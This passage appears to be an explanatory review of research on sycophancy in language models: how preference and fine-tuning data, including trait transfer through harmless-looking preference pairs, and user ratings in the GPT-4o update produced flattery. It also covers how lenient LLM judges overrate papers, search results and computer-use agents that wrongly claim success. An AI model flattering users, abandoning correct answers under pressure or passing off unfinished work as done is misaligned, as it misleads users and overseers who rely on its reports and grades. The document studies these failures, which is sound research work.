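Yang and colleagues also examined the training data. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activations when it gave an answer that matched a user's opinion and when it gave the opposite answer. They then measured how far the activations for each training example pointed in the direction of that difference. On average, fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same in two of the three model families, and preference data scored somewhat higher in the third, OLMo 3. But the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were for fine-tuning. The researchers infer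 that fine-tuning exposes a model to more sycophancy.

Counting examples in this way isn't quite a fair comparison, because preference tuning learns from the difference between two replies. In all three families, the chosen replies pointed further in the sycophantic direction than the rejected ones. But the direction may partly reflect a pleasant tone rather than sycophancy, since the highest-scoring datasets tend to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun". That would make it more interesting for studying praise, but weaker as evidence about agreement.

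Even if fine-tuning data is the main source of praise for users, that praise may still originate in people's preferences. Much of the fine-tuning data for these models consists of replies from stronger models that had already been through preference tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. If raters rewarded one assistant for opening with "great question", and a developer then used its replies as examples, the next assistant could learn to do the same without being trained on any preference pairs.

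*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for OLMo 3. The researchers asked the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions and then objected with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" After preference tuning, the rate at which it abandoned correct answers rose from 12% to 32%. The preference data contained no clear examples of a model giving in to an objection. When exactly one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen reply only 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a true premise. The effect seems to come from which models wrote the replies. In half of the data, a large model that often gives in wrote every chosen reply, and a small model that rarely does wrote every rejected one. Training on that half alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen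 and rejected replies reduced it to 0.6%. So a trait can pass from one model to another through pairs that look harmless, and searching the data for flattering replies might miss it.

Both studies found that preference tuning made OLMo 3 more sycophantic and Tülu 3 somewhat less so on tests where the user disputes a correct answer. The studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. They disagree mainly about the size of the change in OLMo 3, which Yang and colleagues measured at 3 points and Blank and colleagues at 20.

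The tests put very different pressure on the model. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write objections, many of them with invented arguments or citations for a particular wrong answer. The fine-tuned OLMo 3 already gave way to these 60% of the time. Blank and colleagues used short objections without supporting arguments, on questions that every model in their study had answered correctly. The fine-tuned model usually resisted those, so preference tuning had much more room to make a difference.

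Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain why the rate of changed answers can mislead. A model switches to the answer a user suggests only if the suggestion's influence exceeds the model's lead, which is how strongly it preferred its own answer to the suggested one. They measure both in log-odds. Suppose a model's lead is 1 and the user's suggestion takes away 1.5, so the model switches. After more training, its lead is 3 and the same suggestion takes away 2.5, so the model keeps its answer even though the user now has more influence than before.

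Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model families and found two behaviours with different origins. Base models already moved towards an answer suggested in the question, and more so if the suggestion came from a professor. But they largely kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every model with later training gave way to that objection more often than its base model did. Studies can therefore disagree about whether sycophancy originates before or after fine-tuning, depending on which behaviour they test. The prompt format also matters. Where a base model had no chat format, Yang and colleagues ended the prompt with "Revised Answer", which may have encouraged the model to change its answer and could help explain OLMo 3's 78.4%.

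None of these tests measures praise of users' work. The advice test comes closest because it scores emotional validation, which rose sharply after fine-tuning in all three model families. But Vennemeyer and colleagues found that an existing score for emotional validation could not identify overpraise. A model could learn to comfort people and to overpraise their work at different stages of training.

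Sharma and colleagues' older work on Claude 2 addresses the question more directly. They tracked how much the model's comments on an argument changed with the user's opinion of it during reinforcement learning. This feedback sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, and it increased as training went on. They concluded that earlier stages of training had probably contributed to it, and that a reward that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it. The result is consistent with the idea that both reinforcement learning and earlier training play a part, though it comes from one model and the measure captures only shifts in tone.

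### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o produced flattery in a product that 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI published two accounts of the problem within about a week. They are the best public description of how users' approval can enter training, but OpenAI released no data that outsiders could use to check its explanation.

OpenAI's first account described replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". According to that account, the company regularly uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to behave. OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not properly considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A compliment on a business plan may please the plan's author at first and look worse once the bills arrive, but the author has usually rated the reply by then.

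In its second account, from May 2, OpenAI said that it combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that the weight of each signal affects the result. The April update combined the new reward from thumbs ratings with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

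OpenAI considered the ratings often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies, and that this had probably amplified the shift toward flattery. This is a weaker claim than saying the ratings caused the flattery. OpenAI did not report training the same model without the ratings, which would have shown how much they contributed.

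Such ratings may reward praise more than the datasets in the audit do. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judged replies as if they had written the requests, whereas someone who rates a comment on their own business plan already cares about the plan. They also see one reply at a time, so they may never learn that another reply would have mentioned the van.

By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

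Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch process did not include the sycophancy tests that might have confirmed this. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update largely because of those users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials go well. Because users' approval had also helped to train the model, a trial that measured approval was unlikely to reveal that the model had become sycophantic.

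## What lenient grading is and how to measure it

A pass-or-fail grader is lenient if the share of bad work it accepts is larger than the share of good work it rejects. For example, a grader that rejects 2 of 50 sound business plans and accepts 20 of 50 unsound ones is lenient. A grader that makes 11 mistakes of each kind on the same plans is equally accurate but isn't lenient.

Two rates describe a judge of this kind. The true positive rate is the share of good work the judge accepts, here 48 of 50, or 96%. The true negative rate is the share of bad work it rejects, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Medical statisticians call these sensitivity and specificity. To measure them, someone has to establish which plans are sound without relying on the judge.

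For numerical scores, the simplest measure is the judge's average score minus the average score the work deserves. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu built the answers from known parts, so the correct marks were certain. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge gave 0.46 marks too many on average. It credited 10.4% of the missing items and overlooked only 0.1% of those present.

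If nobody knows the deserved scores, researchers can still compare judges who have scored the same work. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does this with a many-facet Rasch model, which models the odds that a judge gives a score of c + 1 rather than c:

log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ

θ is the quality of the work, ρ is the judge's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and τ is how hard it is to move up from c. A judge whose severity is one point lower has about 2.7 times the odds of giving the higher score, regardless of the work. But the model only measures judges' severity relative to one another, so if every judge on a panel is equally lenient, its estimates of the work's quality will be too high.

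Measuring a judge's consistency can't replace comparing its verdicts with known correct marks. Zhu calculated a standard reliability statistic for the checklist verdicts and got almost the same value for the lenient judge (0.522) as for the correct marks (0.523).

### Other faults that can look like leniency

Random error can raise the number of plans a judge accepts even if the judge isn't lenient. Suppose 20 of 100 plans are sound, and the judge wrongly rejects 10% of the sound plans and wrongly accepts 10% of the unsound ones. It accepts 18 sound plans and 8 unsound ones, so 26 pass instead of 20. The total is too high because there are more unsound plans to misjudge than sound ones.

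A judge may also be poor at telling good work from bad, which is a different fault from having a low standard. Signal-detection theory separates the two by assuming that a judge accepts work when the evidence for its quality exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas, where H is the share of good work accepted and F the share of bad work accepted:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

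c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. d′ measures how well the judge tells good work from bad. c measures where the judge sets its threshold and is negative for lenient judges. The lenient judge of business plans has H = 0.96 and F = 0.40, which gives d′ ≈ 2.0 and c ≈ −0.75. A judge that accepts a random 96% of plans has a d′ of 0 and a c of −1.75.

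Training on praise could plausibly lower a model's threshold for passing work without reducing its ability to detect flaws. If a model instead fails to detect flaws, such as the missing van in the herb-delivery plan, telling it to be stricter may only make it reject more good plans. The two problems are hard to distinguish in practice, because a judge that passes any work in which it finds no fault becomes more lenient as it misses more faults.

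A preference for long answers raises scores too, but only for long answers. Researchers can test for it by padding a text and checking whether the verdict changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used a fixed passage of harmless filler and measured a length bias of 0.547 for a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and roughly 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. If a judge overrates weak plans even when they are as short as the good ones, length can't explain the high scores.

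Many judges also give too many scores near the middle of the scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that when the human score for an essay rose by one level, the judges' scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 of a level. Noise in the human scores explains part of this, but the scores of a judge as noisy as a single human rater would have risen by more than 0.50 of a level.

This compression looks like leniency when most of the work is weak and like severity when most of it is strong. Suppose a judge moves every score 60% of the way towards 5. A plan that deserves 2 gets 3.8, and a plan that deserves 9 gets 6.6. The herb-delivery plan, which deserves 3, would get 4.2. This compression could never lift it above 5, so a score of 7 needs another explanation. Researchers need work from the whole range of quality to tell the two faults apart, because a purely lenient judge raises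 scores throughout, while a compressing judge raises low scores and lowers high ones.

### An early model of leniency

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues measured leniency in a 2024 paper, *Judging the Judges*, which is separate from the 2026 paper on swapping judges that has the same main title. They gave 11 language models reference answers and had them mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect. Individual human graders agreed with the human majority 98.5% of the time, so there was little doubt about which answers were right.

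The model of leniency has two parameters. With probability Pc, the judge applies the marking criteria correctly. Otherwise its verdict has nothing to do with the answer and comes out as "correct" with probability P+. It follows that:

share of bad answers accepted = (1 − Pc) · P+

share of good answers rejected = (1 − Pc) · (1 − P+)

The first share is larger than the second whenever P+ is above 0.5, as it was for 10 of the 11 judges. These are the estimates for five of them, with the error rates they imply:

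| Judge | Pc | P+ | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | 0.3% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

P+ alone is a poor guide to how many bad answers a model accepts. Llama 3 70B has a higher P+ than Mistral 7B but accepts less than half as many, because it guesses much less often.

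All of these judges are now old, and the model simplifies by treating a judge as a weighted coin flip. GPT-4 rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that left out part of the required detail, such as a list of the Tudor monarchs that gives "Edward" for Edward VI. A judge's leniency therefore depends on which mistakes the test contains. A judge that does well on plainly wrong answers may still do badly on business plans, where the usual mistake is to leave something out.

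### Fourteen judges and 366 faulty programs

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, studied a harder task with no single right answer. Fourteen language models wrote comments to help high-school students fix 366 faulty Python programs from 69 assignments. All 14 models then judged whether every comment, including their own, was valid. Human experts labelled the 5,973 comments from six of the models and found 453 of them (about 7.5%) invalid, because they gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

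Most of the 14 judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by every judge, and only 2% were rejected by every judge.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%). Judging by the signal-detection formulas, it seems to have been stricter rather than better at telling valid comments from invalid ones. Its d′ is about 1.07, almost the same as the 1.08 of a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones. The two differ in threshold, with a c of −0.45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −1.21 for the other judge. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro was lenient by the definition used here, since it accepted 46.5% of invalid comments and rejected only 16.2% of valid ones.

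Jain and colleagues call this pattern "agreeableness bias", but the experiment doesn't show that the judges were trying to please anyone. The prompt presented the comments as a teaching assistant's and asked whether they were valid, and it involved no user who hoped for a good mark. To reject a bad comment, a judge had to understand the student's program, the proposed fix and the failed tests. Either missed errors or undue trust in a teaching assistant could account for much of the leniency.

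### Why high accuracy can hide leniency

When bad work is rare, a judge can accept nearly all of it and still be right most of the time. The table below assumes that 7.5% of comments are invalid, as in this experiment. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates.

| Judge | True positive rate | True negative rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
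| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 50.0% |
| Illustrative lenient judge | 96% | 25% | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% | 68.7% |

Ranking the judges by accuracy puts them in exactly the wrong order, with a judge that never reads the comments in first place. Thakur and colleagues found a similar problem with trivia answers: judges that agreed with people more than 90% of the time could still be off by more than 10 points on a model's total score.

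*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by that measure. In 100,000 simulated cases, balanced accuracy picked the best judge for ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy. But the measure doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too harsh. A harsh judge that accepts 25% of good work and rejects 96% of bad work would also get 60.5%. You need both rates to tell whether a judge is lenient, and Zhu also recommends reporting them.

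### How leniency distorts a total

The two rates determine how good a system will appear to be. If θ is the share of its answers that are really right, the judge will accept this share:

apparent score = TPR · θ + (1 − TNR) · (1 − θ)

A judge with a true positive rate of 0.96 and a true negative rate of 0.25 accepts 96% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones. If a system is right 92.5% of the time, its apparent score is 0.96 × 0.925 + 0.75 × 0.075, or 94.4%, which is about two points too high. If a system is right half the time, its apparent score is 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 85.5%, which is 35.5 points too high.

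The judge also shrinks the gap between the two systems from 42.5 points to 8.9. Collot and colleagues show that the measured gap always equals the true gap multiplied by Youden's J (TPR + TNR − 1), which is 0.21 here. When the scores are used as a training reward, this shrinkage can matter more than the inflated totals.

A lenient judge can even give totals that are too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which the two kinds of error cancel out:

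break-even score = (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR)

The judge overrates systems below this score and underrates systems above it. For the judge in the example, that break-even score is 94.9%, so it overrates almost every system. In the two-parameter model from 2024, the formula reduces to P+, so GPT-4 should have underrated any model that was right more than 69% of the time.

GPT-4 gave seven of the nine models lower totals than the human graders did, even though it accepted bad answers at a higher rate than it rejected good ones. But three of those seven had human scores below 69%, where the formula predicts an inflated total, so GPT-4's error rates must have varied from one model's answers to another's.

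### Voting, vetoes and calibration

Jain and colleagues first tried to correct the totals by having all 14 judges vote. They measured success by the largest error in the estimated share of valid comments for any of the six models with human labels. The worst single judge had an error of 17.6 points. A majority vote reduced this only to 14.8 points, partly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or in the wrong format. Repairing most of these verdicts reduced the error to 4.8 points.

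A veto rule, which rejected a comment if at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid, worked better than a majority vote. The largest error fell to 2.8 points, and the true negative rate rose from 19.2% to 30.9%. Setting the four-vote threshold also required human labels.

The panel still accepted 69% of the invalid comments. Its totals were nearly right because it also rejected 4.5% of the valid comments, which were far more numerous, so the errors almost cancelled out. This depends on most comments being valid, as 86.5% to 95.4% were for each of the six models. At the same error rates, a system whose comments were valid half the time would score 82%.

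Adding more votes does little to correct errors that the judges share. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found little benefit from larger juries for this reason, and the invalid comments that all 14 judges accepted would be accepted under any voting rule.

The other remedy was to estimate the judges' error rates and correct for them. Each of the 14 judges had rated each of the 14 models, which gave 196 apparent scores. Jain and colleagues assumed that all 196 followed the formula for the apparent score, and searched for the 14 true shares and 28 error rates that fitted them best. Without human labels, this method was off by as much as 15.8 points, because a high apparent score can come from either good comments or a lenient judge.

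Human labels help settle which it is. The researchers added a penalty for departing from the labelled results and gave the true negative rates the most weight. Labels for one model's comments made the method about as accurate as the veto. With labels for five models, the error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. This is a good result, but the method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, and the researchers tested it only on models that were mostly right.

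### Recovering the true score

With a single judge and known error rates, the correction takes one line. Lee and colleagues use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, which simply solves the earlier equation for θ:

true score = (apparent score + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

For the system with an apparent score of 85.5%, this gives (0.855 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21, or 50%. For the system with an apparent score of 94.4%, it gives 92.5%.

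Developers have to estimate the two rates from a calibration set, a sample of work that both people and the judge have marked. Small errors in these estimates have large effects because the formula divides by 0.21. If the calibration set gave a true negative rate of 0.30 instead of 0.25, the first system's corrected score would be 60%, and if it gave 0.20, the score would be 34%.

With 100 good and 100 bad answers in the calibration set, the variance formula from Lee and colleagues gives a 95% margin of about 22 points either way for this system. Having the judge mark more answers won't narrow the margin further, because the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled sample. For a judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.7, the margin would be about 9 points.

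Having people mark a random sample of the system's answers may be better than using the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge is worth using, assuming it can mark an unlimited number of answers. If its two rates are equal, both must be at least about 85%, and at that level the judge helps only with systems that are right about half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

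### When the correction fails

The formula allows the calibration set and the test set to contain different shares of good work. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied that share and found an average bias of less than 0.7 points. But the judge's error rates must be the same on both sets, and they can easily differ if two systems make different kinds of mistakes or write in different styles.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Another model, Mistral Large, saw their reasoning without the final answer and judged whether it led to the right one. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's responses that had reached the right answer, but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Fiedler then corrected both models' scores with the error rates measured on Qwen, as a developer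 might do to save on human labels:

| Model | True accuracy | Judge's raw score | Score corrected with Qwen's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.6% | 69.9% | 24.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.8% | 82.6% | 57.7% |

Gemma was the better model by 4.8 points, but the raw scores put Qwen ahead by about 13. The correction increased that false lead to 33 points.

Using the judge's error rates on Gemma's own responses didn't solve the problem, because the judge was close to guessing on those responses. Its two rates added up to 1.09, and at exactly 1 the formula would divide by zero. The 95% interval for Gemma's corrected score ran from 0 to 100%. A different method, which adjusts the human-marked average and relies less on the judge when the judge is weak, put Gemma ahead by about 14 points, but this overstated its lead. Fiedler advises checking a judge's rates separately for each model, and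 making weaker claims when the rates are low or differ a lot between models.

With too few labels, the correction can also give impossible or very imprecise results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to film recommendations, with one of the two error rates estimated from only three human labels. Three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), with 48 labelled examples for each of two conditions, the corrected difference could be anywhere between −14.6 and +19.7 points.

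A judge's error rates measured before a model is trained may not hold afterwards, because training changes the mistakes the model makes. If the model learns to avoid the errors the judge catches but keeps making those the judge misses, the judge's true negative rate falls, and a correction based on the old rate will overstate the model's improvement.

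## How leniently models grade papers, search results and agents' work

Language models often overrate weak research papers, irrelevant search results and failed computer tasks, but several mark student essays more harshly than people do. A learned tendency to praise users could explain some of the leniency, but so could at least three other explanations, and each predicts a different pattern of errors. The table applies them to the herb-delivery plan, which deserves a 3 and gets a 7.

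| Explanation | Why the plan scores too high | What it predicts in general |
|---|---|---|
| Missed faults | The judge doesn't notice the missing van | Leniency is worst where faults are hard to see, and shrinks when someone points them out |
| Trust in the author's account | The judge believes the sign-up forecast because the plan states it confidently | Confident claims raise scores even when they are false |
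| Avoidance of extreme scores | The judge is reluctant to give a very low mark | Weak work scores too high and excellent work too low |
| Learned positivity | Training on praise has lowered the judge's standard | Scores are too high even when the judge has found the faults, and they rise after training on praise |

Several of these causes can affect the same judge. Avoiding extreme scores couldn't produce a 7 on its own. Only learned positivity is related to flattery. These grading studies didn't compare a model's scores before and after training on praise, but they can show where another cause is enough to explain the scores.

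### Research papers

Much of the evidence on peer review comes from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and another conference, NeurIPS 2022. They told the model to be critical and gave it a sample paper for each score as a reference point. Its ratings still averaged 6.86, compared with 5.70 for the human reviewers.

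Human reviewers gave 168 of the ICLR papers an average of about 6. GPT-5-mini gave 95 of these an 8, 47 a 6, 24 a 5 and 2 a 3, for an average of 6.95. ICLR's scale had no 7 that year, so a model that rated a paper slightly above a 6 had to give it either a 6 or an 8, and the large number of 8s somewhat exaggerates the disagreement.

The inflation was much larger for weak papers. Papers with an average human score of 3.5 gained 2.48 points, while those with an average of 7.5 lost 0.34. Models could produce this pattern by missing faults, which are more common in weak papers, or by avoiding extreme scores. A uniformly lower standard would have raised the strong papers' scores too.

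Zhu and colleagues also calculated that 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers would have been acceptable on the model's scores. But their cut-off was 5, low enough for at least 95% of accepted papers to reach it, so many rejected papers probably reach it on human scores too.

Telling the model to be a tough evaluator reduced the share of papers it scored 8 from 50% to 7%. But it then gave 73% of papers a 6, which still left little room to tell good papers from bad ones.

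Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) found in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* that scores were even flatter when GPT-4o wrote whole reviews of ICLR 2025 papers. Its average rating stayed between 6 and 7 at almost every level of quality. Leniency alone can't explain this, because a lenient judge should still give better papers higher marks. Scores from human reviewers whose wording suggested they had used a language model followed quality much more closely. These reviewers were about 0.4 to 0.5 points more generous than other human reviewers on papers that a separate reviewer had scored 3 or lower, but the difference nearly vanished for better papers.

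The same researchers then gave GPT-4o the human reviews of 230 papers and asked it to write the metareview, which recommends acceptance or rejection. It accepted 44 papers (19.1%), while the conference had accepted 107 (46.5%). GPT-4o was therefore lenient when it had to find the weaknesses itself, but stricter than the conference when human reviewers had already listed them. This pattern is better explained by GPT-4o missing faults than by a general lean towards positive verdicts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because GPT-4o may also have misread the reviewers' scores. For example, ICLR labels an 8 "accept", though reviewers regard it as a very good mark.

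In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three models review 50 ICLR 2026 submissions in the versions that the human reviewers had seen. The conference later rejected 29 of the submissions. The researchers looked in the reviews for phrases such as "highly recommend", "suitable for publication" and "significant contribution".

| Reviewer | Mean score | Mean for accepted papers minus mean for rejected | Reviews with recommending phrases | Mean length in words |
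|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | −0.03 | 47 of 50 | 1,893 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 7.9 | +0.09 | 21 of 50 | 2,579 |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | +0.87 | 16 of 50 | 3,447 |
| Humans | 4.3 | +1.53 | 44 of 192 | 454 |

Llama's recommendations, which the prompt didn't call for, are the closest thing to flattery in the peer-review evidence. But warm wording was only loosely related to high scores. Llama used these phrases more than twice as often as Qwen, though both gave the same average score. GPT-5 used them in 32% of its reviews, compared with 23% for people, but its reviews were more than seven times as long, so there were many more opportunities to include one.

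GPT-5's leniency is also the hardest to explain by missed faults. Its reviews contained a median of 36 concerns, against 11 in a human review. They covered 52% of the weaknesses raised by the human reviewers, whereas a single human reviewer covered 27% of those raised by colleagues. Longer lists match more, and at equal length GPT-5 was about level with people. Still, it found at least as much wrong with these papers as a typical reviewer did and scored them 2.5 points higher. It may have underestimated how serious the problems were or applied a lower standard. Learned positivity is a possible explanation.

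Some recent models are less generous. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared models from three companies on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. Gemini gave relatively high scores, including to some rejected papers. The OpenAI and Claude models gave scores close to those of human reviewers for rejected papers and papers accepted as posters, but lower scores than human reviewers for papers chosen for talks, which are usually the best ones.

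### Papers that model reviewers undervalue

Model reviewers can also be too hard on human authors. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference in which the model DeepSeek-R1 reviewed 100 human-written ICLR papers alongside model-written papers on the same topics. Papers with an average score of at least 6 were accepted, and a model revised the others for up to five more rounds. At the end, 5% of the human-written papers had still not been accepted. Low-scoring human papers tended to be about bias, risks, attacks on models or other limitations, and their scores were lower the more negative words their abstracts contained.

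There is little evidence that these papers deserved better. The real ICLR reviewers had given the persistently rejected ones about 5 out of 10, and the conference had accepted just one. A reviewer that penalizes negative language would still be a problem, but it would differ from a flattering reviewer, which would be lenient even with papers that sound negative.

The result is also consistent with model reviewers trusting what authors say about their own work. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which model reviewers gave too much weight to limitations that authors had admitted. Such reviewers may also be too ready to believe authors' claims about a paper's strengths. In the simulation, the system that produced the model-written papers reported predicted results without running any experiments. DeepSeek-R1 still accepted 78% of these papers in the first round, compared with 49% of the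 human-written ones.

People compared 15 pairs of papers in which the model-written paper had scored much higher than the human-written one. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the model's in 33.3%. The model papers' higher scores may come partly from their style, since human papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 when a model reworded 40% of their text.

### Search results

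Companies and researchers use relevance judgments to test search engines. A judge sees a query and a passage and decides how well the passage meets the searcher's need. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave this task to four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and compared their labels with those of trained human assessors.

On a scale from 0 (non-relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), the models gave a higher label than the assessors 45–67% of the time and a lower one 5–12% of the time. They rarely gave an irrelevant passage a 3 but often gave it a 1 or a 2. When the models could only answer yes or no, they overrated 19–45% of passages and underrated 2–11%.

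Models overrate less often when asked yes-or-no questions, but much of the improvement comes from having fewer ways to be wrong. On the four-point scale, calling a "related" passage "highly relevant" and calling a "highly relevant" one "perfectly relevant" both count as overrating, but only the first changes a yes-or-no verdict. When the researchers converted the graded labels to yes or no, the overrating rate fell below that of the models that had answered yes or no directly. Random error also pushes scores up here, because a passage that deserves a 0 can only be overrated.

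In pairwise tests, each model had to choose the more relevant of two passages, then choose again with the order reversed. The models switched to the other passage on 24–45% of pairs and chose the worse passage both times on only 4–10%. Yu and colleagues count the switches as overrating because they take the model to be treating the worse passage as equal to the better one. The switches could equally be described as a failure to tell the passages apart, combined with a tendency to favour one position.

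The passages in this task came from a standard test collection, and the model wasn't talking to the people who wrote them. Leniency can therefore arise without anyone to flatter, though a habit learned from praising users could in principle carry over to grading passages.

A further experiment points to a more ordinary cause: the models missed faults because they were partly matching words when they should have been checking for an answer. The researchers added one sentence to the start of passages that both people and models had called irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version simply repeated the query. Gemma, the model most affected, called most of those passages perfectly relevant, while Mistral and Qwen mostly did not. Another version answered the question without using its words, saying that "these orange cyprinids" continue to increase in size. Most models gave those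 passages only a 1 or a 2.

### Computer-use agents

A computer-use agent is a model that operates a browser, phone or desktop to carry out a task. Developers often ask another model to judge whether the agent succeeded, and use the verdict to test or train agents. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) is the broadest test of such judges so far, with 27 models and 1,019 runs. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreements.

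Wrongful acceptances outnumbered wrongful rejections three to one across all the judges and about two to one among the strongest. Because 57% of the runs were failures, the ratio would have been about 1.3 to one even if the judges had made errors at the same rate on successes and failures. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting a task that the agent hadn't finished. Jain and colleagues had found a similar imbalance in judgments of feedback on code.

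The table gives results for five of the judges on all runs and on a hard set of 284 runs. The human labellers had disagreed about most of the runs in the hard set, and many of its failures look like successes in the record.

| Judge | Successes accepted, all runs | Failures caught, all runs | Successes accepted, hard set | Failures caught, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
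| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

Qwen3-VL-30B behaves like a judge that accepts everything unless it detects a fault. It almost never rejects a success, and it detects hardly any faults on the hard set. Missed faults are enough to explain this pattern.

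By signal-detection measures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 separated successes from failures about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, with a d′ of 2.8 against 2.6 on all runs and 1.2 against 1.0 on the hard set. But its threshold for judging a run a success was lower, with a c of −0.55 against −0.06 on all runs. Sonnet's extra leniency therefore seems to come from its lower threshold. Learned positivity would have this effect, but so could other differences in training or in how the models read the instructions.

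A few judges were strict, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's d′ was only 2.0 on all runs, so it caught more failures than Sonnet by rejecting more runs of every kind, successful ones included. Leniency varied even among one company's models. Of the three Anthropic models in the table, one was balanced, one lenient and one strict.

Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to the judges relying on the agent's own account. Each judge saw the last five screenshots and a written record of the agent's reasoning and actions at every step. Removing the written record reduced accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judge saw reduced accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5–7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness did.

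A judge that relies on the text could easily believe an agent that wrongly says it has finished, but the text also records the agent's actions. When the researchers removed only the agent's reasoning, accuracy fell by just 1.8 points, so the judges relied more on its actions than on its reasoning. The comparison with screenshots is also uneven, because the judges always had at least one screenshot. A more direct test would add a false claim of success to failed runs and count how many more of them the judges accept.

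Other work on agents also found lenient grading. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) tested judges on about 1,300 runs and found that some caught only half of the failures. The judges often wrote reasoning that explained away the agent's mistakes. In *ARE* (2025), only 53% of the runs accepted by a plainly prompted Llama 3.3 70B had succeeded. A more structured checking procedure built on the same model was more accurate.

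Good design may remove most of the imbalance. *Fara-7B* (2025), which introduces a computer-use agent, combined three judges that examined each run in different ways. Their combined verdict had a false positive rate of 16.7% and a false negative rate of 18.4%, so it was slightly strict if anything.

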